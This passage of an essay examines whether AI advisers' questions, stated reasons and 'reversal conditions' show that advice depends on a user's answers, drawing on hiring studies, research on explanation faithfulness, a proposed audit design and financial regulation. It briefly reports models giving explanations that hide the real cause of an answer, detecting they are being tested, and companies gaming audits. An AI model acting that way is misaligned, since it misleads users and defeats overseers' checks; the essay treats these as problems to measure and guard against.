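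Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million letters from the same site around the launch of the tool. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many important words a letter shared with the job post. The correlation between tailoring and an employer getting in touch fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, so applicants who tailored their letters themselves also benefited less from doing so. The decline was larger among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work. This is worrying for novices, who ask for advice about buying a home only once or twice in their lives and so have little chance to learn that a signal has lost its value.

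Neither study is a clean experiment on signalling. Language models may also have changed which coding jobs people hand to freelancers, and Galdin and Silbert have results only for the applicants employers hired. Galdin and Silbert therefore simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, to isolate the effect of losing the signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the months after the tool's launch.

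Text that is easy to generate can still signal skill. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview with the economist Bo Cowgill about his paper of that name, explains that generative AI narrows the differences between people under some conditions and makes skill easier to see under others. If skilled people gain much more from the tool than unskilled people do, their work may stand out even more. On Freelancer.com, however, differences in tailoring narrowed, because the people who had written the least tailored letters improved the most.

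Advice most resembles freelance proposals in how the signal loses value. A tailored proposal once took a little reading and thought, as a good question still does for a human adviser, but a chatbot can produce either in seconds. However, a freelancer's employer eventually finds out whether the website works, while someone who gets advice may have no such clear test.

### Markers against real outcomes

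Process markers are arguably easier to fake than good outcomes because they require less. An adviser only has to produce the words to ask "How long do you plan to stay?", but for the user to end up better off, someone has to get the fees, the likely rents and the user's plans roughly right. If an adviser tells people who plan to move soon to buy, asking the question more warmly won't make them any better off.

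On that comparison the markers are plainly easier to fake. It doesn't follow that a novice would learn more from an outcome, because bad advisers also get good outcomes by luck. In the rent-or-buy example, 60% of users are long stayers, so an adviser who tells everyone to buy is right 60% of the time. Suppose that right advice turns out well in 80% of cases and wrong advice in 40%, since markets and lives are unpredictable. A tailoring adviser's clients then do well 80% of the time. The other adviser's clients do well

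0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%

of the time. If a user starts from a 30% chance of tailoring and the advice turns out well, that chance rises to 0.24 / 0.688, or about 35%. A question raised it to 66% when few bad advisers asked. It would take seven good outcomes in a row to match that, and hardly anybody buys seven homes.

Because the outcome arrives so late, someone choosing an adviser today can learn only from other people's results, and needs many of them. If each adviser had 100 clients, about 80 of one's and 64 of the other's would do well, and luck would seldom change either number by more than ten. A regulator or a large firm could collect such records, but would also need to track which clients each adviser took on. An estate agent who deals only with families who plan to stay permanently will have a good record even if they give everyone the same advice.

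An actual good outcome is therefore much harder to fake than a process marker, but a single good outcome is weak evidence of tailored advice. It is stronger evidence than a clarifying question only where such questions have become nearly universal, and even then only by a few percentage points.

### Markers against claimed outcomes

A novice usually gets a statement about outcomes, such as "most people in your position are glad they bought". This takes less effort than asking a question, because the adviser can put the same sentence in every reply without any information about the user and without waiting for a response.

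Cronk suggests that people deceive and exaggerate more than other animals partly because language lets them make claims that are hard or impossible to check. His most dramatic example is a warning about the afterlife. The claim about contented home buyers is easier to check, but the user would need to find those buyers and learn how they would have fared as renters.

A claim can even be true and still mislead. The Australian advisers whose clients trusted poor retirement advice could honestly have advertised satisfied clients.

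Asking a question exposes an adviser to some risk of being caught. If a user answers "two years" and the recommendation assumes ten, the error is visible, and a few users will notice. Boasting about past clients carries no such risk unless somebody audits the claim. Claimed outcomes are therefore easier to fake than process markers, and a novice who ignores the adviser's questions in favour of its testimonials is relying on weaker evidence.

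Records that the adviser doesn't write are harder to fake. As tailored letters lost their value on Freelancer.com, employers turned to reputation scores, which the site calculates from each worker's history and reviews. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between those scores and an employer getting in touch rose by 22%. A worker can't raise the score with a click, though newcomers are at a disadvantage because they have no history. A similar score would be less useful for advice, because clients would mostly be rating how the conversation felt, whereas a freelancer's clients can check whether the website they ordered loads.

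### Generic questions against decisive ones

An adviser can ask a generic question, such as "Could you tell me a bit more about your situation?", without knowing anything about housing. A decisive question is one whose answer would change the recommendation. In the rent-or-buy example, length of stay is decisive because buyers pay large fees upfront, and an adviser needs to know about those fees to choose that question over the many other possible ones.

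Biologists call a signal an index if only those with the quality it signals can produce it. Producing it need not take them much effort. Cronk's human example is speaking a dialect fluently with the right accent, which is effortless for a native speaker and nearly impossible for anyone else. A decisive question about an unusual case comes close to being an index of expertise. If a user mentions that they might keep the house and let it after two years, a good adviser will ask whether the mortgage allows letting, while someone reading from a script would move on to the next item.

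Job applications support the distinction. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com were willing to pay for the job-specific part of a proposal, but their willingness to pay for the general part, such as clear English and a professional tone, was not distinguishable from zero. Galdin and Silbert found that both parts took effort, but an applicant can polish a general paragraph once and send it to every employer. A generic question has the same weakness because it can be reused for every user. *Labor market signals* (2026) similarly finds that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters mostly in standardised sections that had little influence, and that the improvement didn't lead to more interviews.

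The same evidence shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. The writing tool on Freelancer.com raised scores that rested mainly on job-specific content. An adviser also doesn't need deep knowledge to ask a decisive question about a common decision, because anyone can copy it from a guide for first-time buyers. Suppose, again with invented rates, that advisers who tailor their advice ask the decisive question 80% of the time and others ask it 30% of the time. Hearing the question raises the chance that the advice is tailored from 30% to 53%. If the others learn to ask it 70% of the time, hearing it raises the chance to only 33%.

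Users can also justify the 53% estimate only if they recognise the question as decisive. A novice may not know that length of stay matters more than, say, whether they have a garden now. If all the questions sound equally sensible to them, they have learned only that the adviser asked something. Where nearly every adviser does that, the right estimate is still about 31%. An expert could conclude more from the same conversation.

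A decisive question is harder to fake than a generic one, but it is better evidence that an adviser knows what matters than that the adviser cares about the client. An estate agent who has already decided to sell a client a house knows that length of stay matters, and can ask about it as skilfully as an honest adviser. Among the American doctors whom Weiner and colleagues recorded, failing to ask was the bigger problem, so a patient could infer a good deal from a well-aimed question. The inference is weaker with a language model trained on vast amounts of text about buying homes, because it can find the right question far more easily than a busy doctor can.

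## What would make these markers trustworthy to a novice?

A language model can easily come up with the right question to ask a home buyer, so a novice needs evidence of what the adviser does with the answer. That evidence could come from the conversation or from outside it. It helps only if a novice can use it and if faking it takes more effort than tailoring the advice. It also matters whether anyone has tried using such evidence.

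### Advice that states what would change it

An adviser can name the answer that decided its recommendation and add a reversal condition, which is a fact about the user that, if different, would change the recommendation. In the rent-or-buy exchange, where the user expects to stay about ten years, a good version might read as follows (the five-year figure is invented):

> I recommend buying, mainly because you expect to stay about ten years. It takes roughly five years to earn back the fees for buying and selling. If you thought you might leave before then, I would recommend renting.

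An empty version might read:

> Based on what you've told me, buying is the right choice for you. If your circumstances change significantly, you may want to reconsider.

A chatbot could send the empty version to every user, changing "buying" to "renting" where necessary. In the good version, it commits to a claim that could prove wrong.

The good version contains a claim about housing and a claim about the adviser. The first is that the fees take about five years to earn back, and the second is that the adviser would have recommended renting to someone leaving sooner. A novice can benefit from the housing claim even if the claim about the adviser is false. Someone who typed "about ten years" while waiting to hear about a job abroad learns that the job matters, and can look up the five-year figure elsewhere. But only the claim about the adviser is evidence that the advice depended on the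 user's answer.

A chatbot can easily fake a reversal condition. Even if it tells everyone to buy, it may have picked up from its training text the rule that people should rent if they will stay less than five years, and it can add that rule to every reply. Unlike a clarifying question, the condition gives users a way to test the chatbot. They can start a new conversation, say they will stay four years, and see whether it recommends renting.

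### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An adviser's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. One way to test this is to add a cue that pushes a model towards a particular answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the cue. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is part of this research and states its finding in the title. In the housing example, a chatbot might be swayed by a remark that the user's parents want them to buy, but cite only the length of stay.

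Reversal conditions allow a more direct test. One can ask a model what would have changed its answer, make that change, and see what happens. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one task, the models predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. The researchers ran all 1,600 combinations of these values, so they knew exactly where each model's prediction changed. They then asked the model to alter each house so that its prediction would flip, and showed it the altered house in a new conversation. Two other tasks, about incomes and heart disease, worked the same way.

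| What the researchers asked for | Change flipped the prediction (income task) | Change was the smallest that would flip it (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Any change that would flip the prediction | 97% | 3% |
| The smallest such change | 36% | 15% |

When free to choose, the models often named changes so large that they were almost certain to work. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 picked the largest one available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. In housing advice, this would be like saying "I would recommend renting if you were leaving next week", which doesn't help someone unsure whether they will stay three years or six. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually named one that was too small, like an adviser who wrongly claims that staying nine years instead of ten would have changed the recommendation to renting.

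Mayne and colleagues suggest that training gives models no reason to learn to predict how they would behave in a separate conversation. They read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. Telling the model to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

These models are old, and larger ones may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on ten open models, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling in model size came with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of changes that flipped the model's answer. But a model can often flip its verdict on a film review by swapping a harsh word for a kind one. Length of stay is more like the house-price task, because the model has to find a threshold.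 The 2025 study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success on tasks with thresholds.

Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less accurate. When they had a model identify the key evidence before making its changes, the changes were smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as important, but overall they flipped the model's answer less often. If a company trained an adviser to give reasons that people find sensible, its reversal conditions could become less accurate in the same way, and a novice would have trouble noticing.

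Some of the researchers behind the house-price test later reached a more favourable conclusion with a different method. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided hidden cues because newer models fall for them less often. They asked instead whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. A model answered a question about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted its answer for a similar person who differed in one or two facts, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

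gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

People benefit from explanations too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people and language models a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and had them predict its answer to an altered version, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Both groups predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer. The weaker of two judge models gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without the explanation. The weaker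 model's larger gain is mildly encouraging for novices, though a weak language model is a poor stand-in for a person who knows little about housing.

Most of these gains seem to come from learning what any capable model would give weight to, rather than from a model's insight into itself. In the 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 36% to 32%. A small part of the gain does seem to come from self-knowledge, since a model's own explanations did better in all five families.

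Some explanations were also misleading. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models whose rates the study lists, 6% to 9% led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although a reader who trusted its explanation would have predicted that it wouldn't.

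A user can also challenge a stated reason by supplying whatever the adviser claimed was missing. If the chatbot rules out renting because the user "hasn't mentioned needing to move for work", the user can mention it and ask again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested this with small open models that chose between candidates, such as films, from short profiles. When a model gave a missing fact as its reason for rejecting a candidate, Rastogi added either a sentence supplying that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

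In one group of three models, when only one of the two sentences switched the recommendation to the rejected candidate, the relevant sentence did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. A second group showed no clear effect. In another run, the same irrelevant sentence in a candidate's profile did more to switch the recommendation to that candidate if the model had rejected them than if it hadn't mentioned them. A changed recommendation may therefore show only that the user brought up renting again. Rastogi also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Users can catch that mistake without expertise, at least when they typed the fact themselves.

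### Asking for the rule before giving the answer

Users can also ask what the chatbot would recommend for different answers before they give their own. When it asks how long they plan to stay, they can reply, "Before I answer, what would you recommend for two years, five years and ten?" They can then answer and compare the new recommendation with the earlier ones.

If the chatbot would recommend buying in all three cases, the question doesn't affect the choice between renting and buying, at least for those answers. If it says that people staying two years should rent, but then tells a user who answers "two years" to buy, the user can spot the contradiction by comparing the two statements, even if they have never heard of purchase fees.

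That is easier than most checking, but people may still not do it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with planted mistakes, 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. Yet for most of the faulty plans, no one named the mistake. Users who ask for the rule at least know which two statements to compare.

An adviser that would otherwise have ignored the answer can pass this check by following the rule it stated, but then it is using the answer. Asking for the rule may therefore cause tailoring as well as test for it. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too much on their own early replies, which is harmful when the early reply is a guess but could help when it is a sensible rule.

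For the same reason, seeing a chatbot follow its rule doesn't show what it would have recommended if the user had never asked for one. The house-price test avoided this problem by using a new conversation for each altered house, so the model's earlier answer could not influence the new one. The rule could also be backwards, even if the chatbot follows it consistently. But a novice who has the whole rule in writing can check it with a mortgage broker or against a guide for first-time buyers.

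The method becomes unwieldy when an adviser asks several questions. Five questions with three possible answers each give 243 combinations, so it is more practical to ask which questions could change the recommendation, and how. Knowing the rule in advance also makes it easier for users to fool themselves. Someone who badly wants a house and hears that five years is the threshold may decide they will probably stay that long.

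In the experiments on altered houses and film reviews, models answered first and were asked only afterwards what would change their answers. The experiments don't show how well models state a rule in advance, or how often they then follow it.

### Trying a different answer

A user can also start a new conversation, change only the length of stay and compare the recommendations. If "ten years" leads to buying and "two years" to renting, the advice may depend on the answer, but the difference could also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs and explanations for identical inputs. If a chatbot ignores the length of stay and recommends buying 70% of the time, two conversations with it will end in different recommendations 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Repeating each conversation several times reduces the role of chance,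 but it doesn't show a novice whether the advice changed in the right direction, and an adviser can easily vary its advice arbitrarily. Advice that stays the same may be right for both answers. The check is most useful to someone who already has a specific claim to test, such as the five-year reversal condition.

### An audit of answer-dependence

Experts could make the same comparison for many kinds of user and publish the results. A novice would then rely on the audit instead of the conversation. For advice on renting or buying, an audit might work like this:

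1. Auditors assemble pairs of user profiles that differ in one or two facts. Some pairs differ in facts that ought to matter, such as length of stay or debts. Others differ in facts that ought not to, such as the user's first name.
2. Before seeing any advice, several housing experts separately judge whether the recommendation should change between the two profiles, and in which direction. The auditors drop pairs on which the experts disagree.
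3. A program plays each user. It opens with the same short request and reveals a fact only when the adviser asks about it.
4. The program repeats each conversation, perhaps 20 times, and records how often the adviser recommends buying.
5. The auditors calculate the shift for each pair, meaning the difference in percentage points between how often the adviser recommends buying to one user and to the other.

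They then publish two scores:

missed dependence = 100 − average shift in the direction the experts expected

spurious dependence = average size of the shift where the experts expected none

The table applies these scores to five invented advisers, ignoring chance. Length of stay should matter, but first name should not.

| Adviser | Recommends buying to long stayers | Recommends buying to short stayers | Missed dependence | Spurious dependence |
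|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the answer well | 95% | 5% | 10 | 0 |
| Tells everyone to buy | 100% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 70% | 70% | 100 | 0 |
| Uses the answer backwards | 5% | 95% | 190 | 0 |
| Uses the answer and the user's name | 80% | 20% | 40 | 30 |

A score above 100 for missed dependence means the adviser does worse than it would by ignoring the answer. The adviser that picks at random would look responsive in 42% of single comparisons, but it gets the same audit score as the adviser that tells everyone to buy.

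The audit gives no credit for asking questions. An adviser that never asks about length of stay has the same information about both users, so any difference in its advice is due to chance and the audit counts the fact as missed. Auditors who want to know why an adviser missed a fact can record whether that fact came up in the conversation, as the 4C method does for doctors.

Profiles are better drawn from real data than invented. In the 2026 study of explanations, Mayne and colleagues took their pairs from existing records of patients, employees and others. They criticise tests that change one fact at a time for missing how facts combine, and found that artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients. Housing auditors could likewise draw on household surveys to avoid impossible profiles, such as a 19-year-old with three grown children.

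Auditors would also have to allow for chance. If a chatbot recommends buying 70% of the time, its rates for two identical users would differ by an average of about 12 percentage points by chance over 20 conversations with each. Testing some identical pairs would show how much to subtract from the score. A program could easily run the 8,000 conversations needed to audit 200 pairs. Expert review would be harder, because three experts spending five minutes each on every pair would need 50 hours in total.

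An audit is much harder to fake than anything in the conversation, because an adviser can do well on profiles it has never seen only by tailoring its advice so that each user gets the right option. A company could still cheat on the audit itself by submitting a better version of its chatbot than the one it sells, or by training it to recognise test users. In rare cases, Mayne and colleagues saw signs that models had detected they were being tested. Auditors can make cheating harder by testing the public version without warning, writing as ordinary users do, and replacing the profiles each time.

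The score would still be an average, but a novice cares about one conversation. An adviser might handle length of stay well but ignore debts, so auditors should publish a score for each fact. A score in one subject may also not apply to another. In the 2026 study, the average gain from explanations ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes, so how well a model explains its behaviour depends heavily on the topic. The audit would not cover questions on which the experts disagree, such as whether to live near ageing parents or a better job.

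Reading a published score takes no expertise, though novices would have to trust the auditor. Trusting an auditor is easier than judging a chatbot because the auditor can release old profiles and transcripts after each round for rival companies and other experts to check. In the model of checking and mimicry, checking is never worthwhile for a novice who exposes one imitator in twenty. If looking up a score takes 0.05 points of effort and exposes nine imitators in ten, it becomes worthwhile once the share of imitators exceeds 0.05 / (2.8 × 0.9), or about 2%.

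Researchers and regulators have tried parts of this design. Scherer and Lehner used a script to vary the answers they gave to robo-advisers, Weiner and colleagues sent actors to doctors, and the Australian regulator worked with a panel to set benchmarks for retirement advice. A chatbot is easier to audit than a doctor because auditors can repeat the same consultation thousands of times.

### Do the rules reward asking or using?

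Financial regulators already set standards for advisers' questions. In February 2017, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published guidance on robo-advisers. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that the guidance recognises robo-advisers as fiduciaries, meaning that they have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. The National Law Review lists three things that the staff wanted firms to consider about their questionnaires:

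- whether the questions bring in enough information for the firm to conclude that its advice suits the client's finances and goals
- whether the questions are clear
- whether the firm has taken steps to deal with inconsistent answers

InvestmentNews reported in *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* that the SEC's guidance added no new rules. The guidance recommended design features such as pop-up boxes to warn clients when their answers conflict.

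The point about sufficient information comes closest to requiring firms to use the answers, because a firm can hardly conclude that its advice suits a client without considering what the client said. Good advice also requires clear questions and consistent answers, but a firm could have both and still recommend the same portfolio to everyone.

European rules put more explicit emphasis on using the information a firm collects. Firms that give investment advice must assess suitability, which Finance Magnates' *ESMA Updates Portfolio Management and Robo-Advisor Guidelines* describes as collecting information about a client and then choosing products based on it. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, covers how firms should apply this part of EU investment law. An earlier edition broadened ESMA's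 2012 guidelines to take account of robo-advice. Finance Magnates describes the guidelines as a strong recommendation, not an absolute obligation.

According to the same report, firms should also tell clients about the assessment, so that clients understand why their information is needed and how important it is. This helps if the firm uses the answers, but otherwise it tells clients that their answers matter when they don't. In Sandra and colleagues' experiment, a similar story about personal test results made a useless machine seem more effective.

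The German robo-advisers that Scherer and Lehner tested were subject to European suitability rules, yet three of them used only one answer. A firm may argue that one good question about risk is enough, so this isn't necessarily a breach. Scherer and Lehner suspect that three others relied mainly on the client's experience to satisfy the regulator. If so, rules can also make advice depend more on clients' answers without improving it.

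A rule that required advisers to ask questions could do harm. Li and colleagues tested a model that always asked for clarification before answering, using a fixed template. On questions about financial tables, only 16% of which were ambiguous, its accuracy was 0.177 out of 1, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly. Asking first also lowered its accuracy on questions about written passages. On a set of general questions, 79% of which were ambiguous, it did slightly better than when it answered directly, but its accuracy was still only 0.076. A small model with a crude template is very different from a modern chatbot, but this one would have satisfied a rule that required it to ask every time.

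A European court has gone further towards requiring reversal conditions, though in a case about credit rather than advice. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that people in this position are entitled to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision and how, and that giving them the algorithm alone is not enough. It adds that telling them how far different data would have led to a different result could be appropriate.

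The judgment concerns automated decisions about people, whereas a home buyer makes the final decision after hearing the chatbot's advice. It also allows other kinds of explanation. But it shows that a court can find it reasonable to expect a company to say what would have changed the result. Companies that object because of trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. An audit based on conversations would avoid that dispute because it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

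Liability could make it expensive for a company to ignore a user's answers, and in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model it can replace the customer's own checks. A chatbot's user may have better evidence than a doctor's patient, because the transcript records that the user typed "two years" and that the chatbot recommended buying. If the company still has the same version of the model, an expert could rerun the conversation with different answers and show the court whether the recommendation changes.

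The threat has to be large enough to deter the company. In the rent-or-buy example, a short stayer loses 7 points by buying instead of renting. If one in 50 misled short stayers sued and recovered the full loss, the company would pay an average of only 0.14 points for each one it misled. Many would never sue because they would blame the housing market for their loss.

Liability could also discourage advisers from asking questions. If a chatbot asks how long the user will stay and then ignores the answer, there is written proof that it did so, whereas a company whose chatbot never asks can claim it didn't know. A duty to gather enough information, like the one the SEC staff describe, would remove that excuse. Companies might also point to the chatbot's remark that the decision was the user's own. Liability would protect novices only if courts gave that remark little weight when the user couldn't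 judge the advice.
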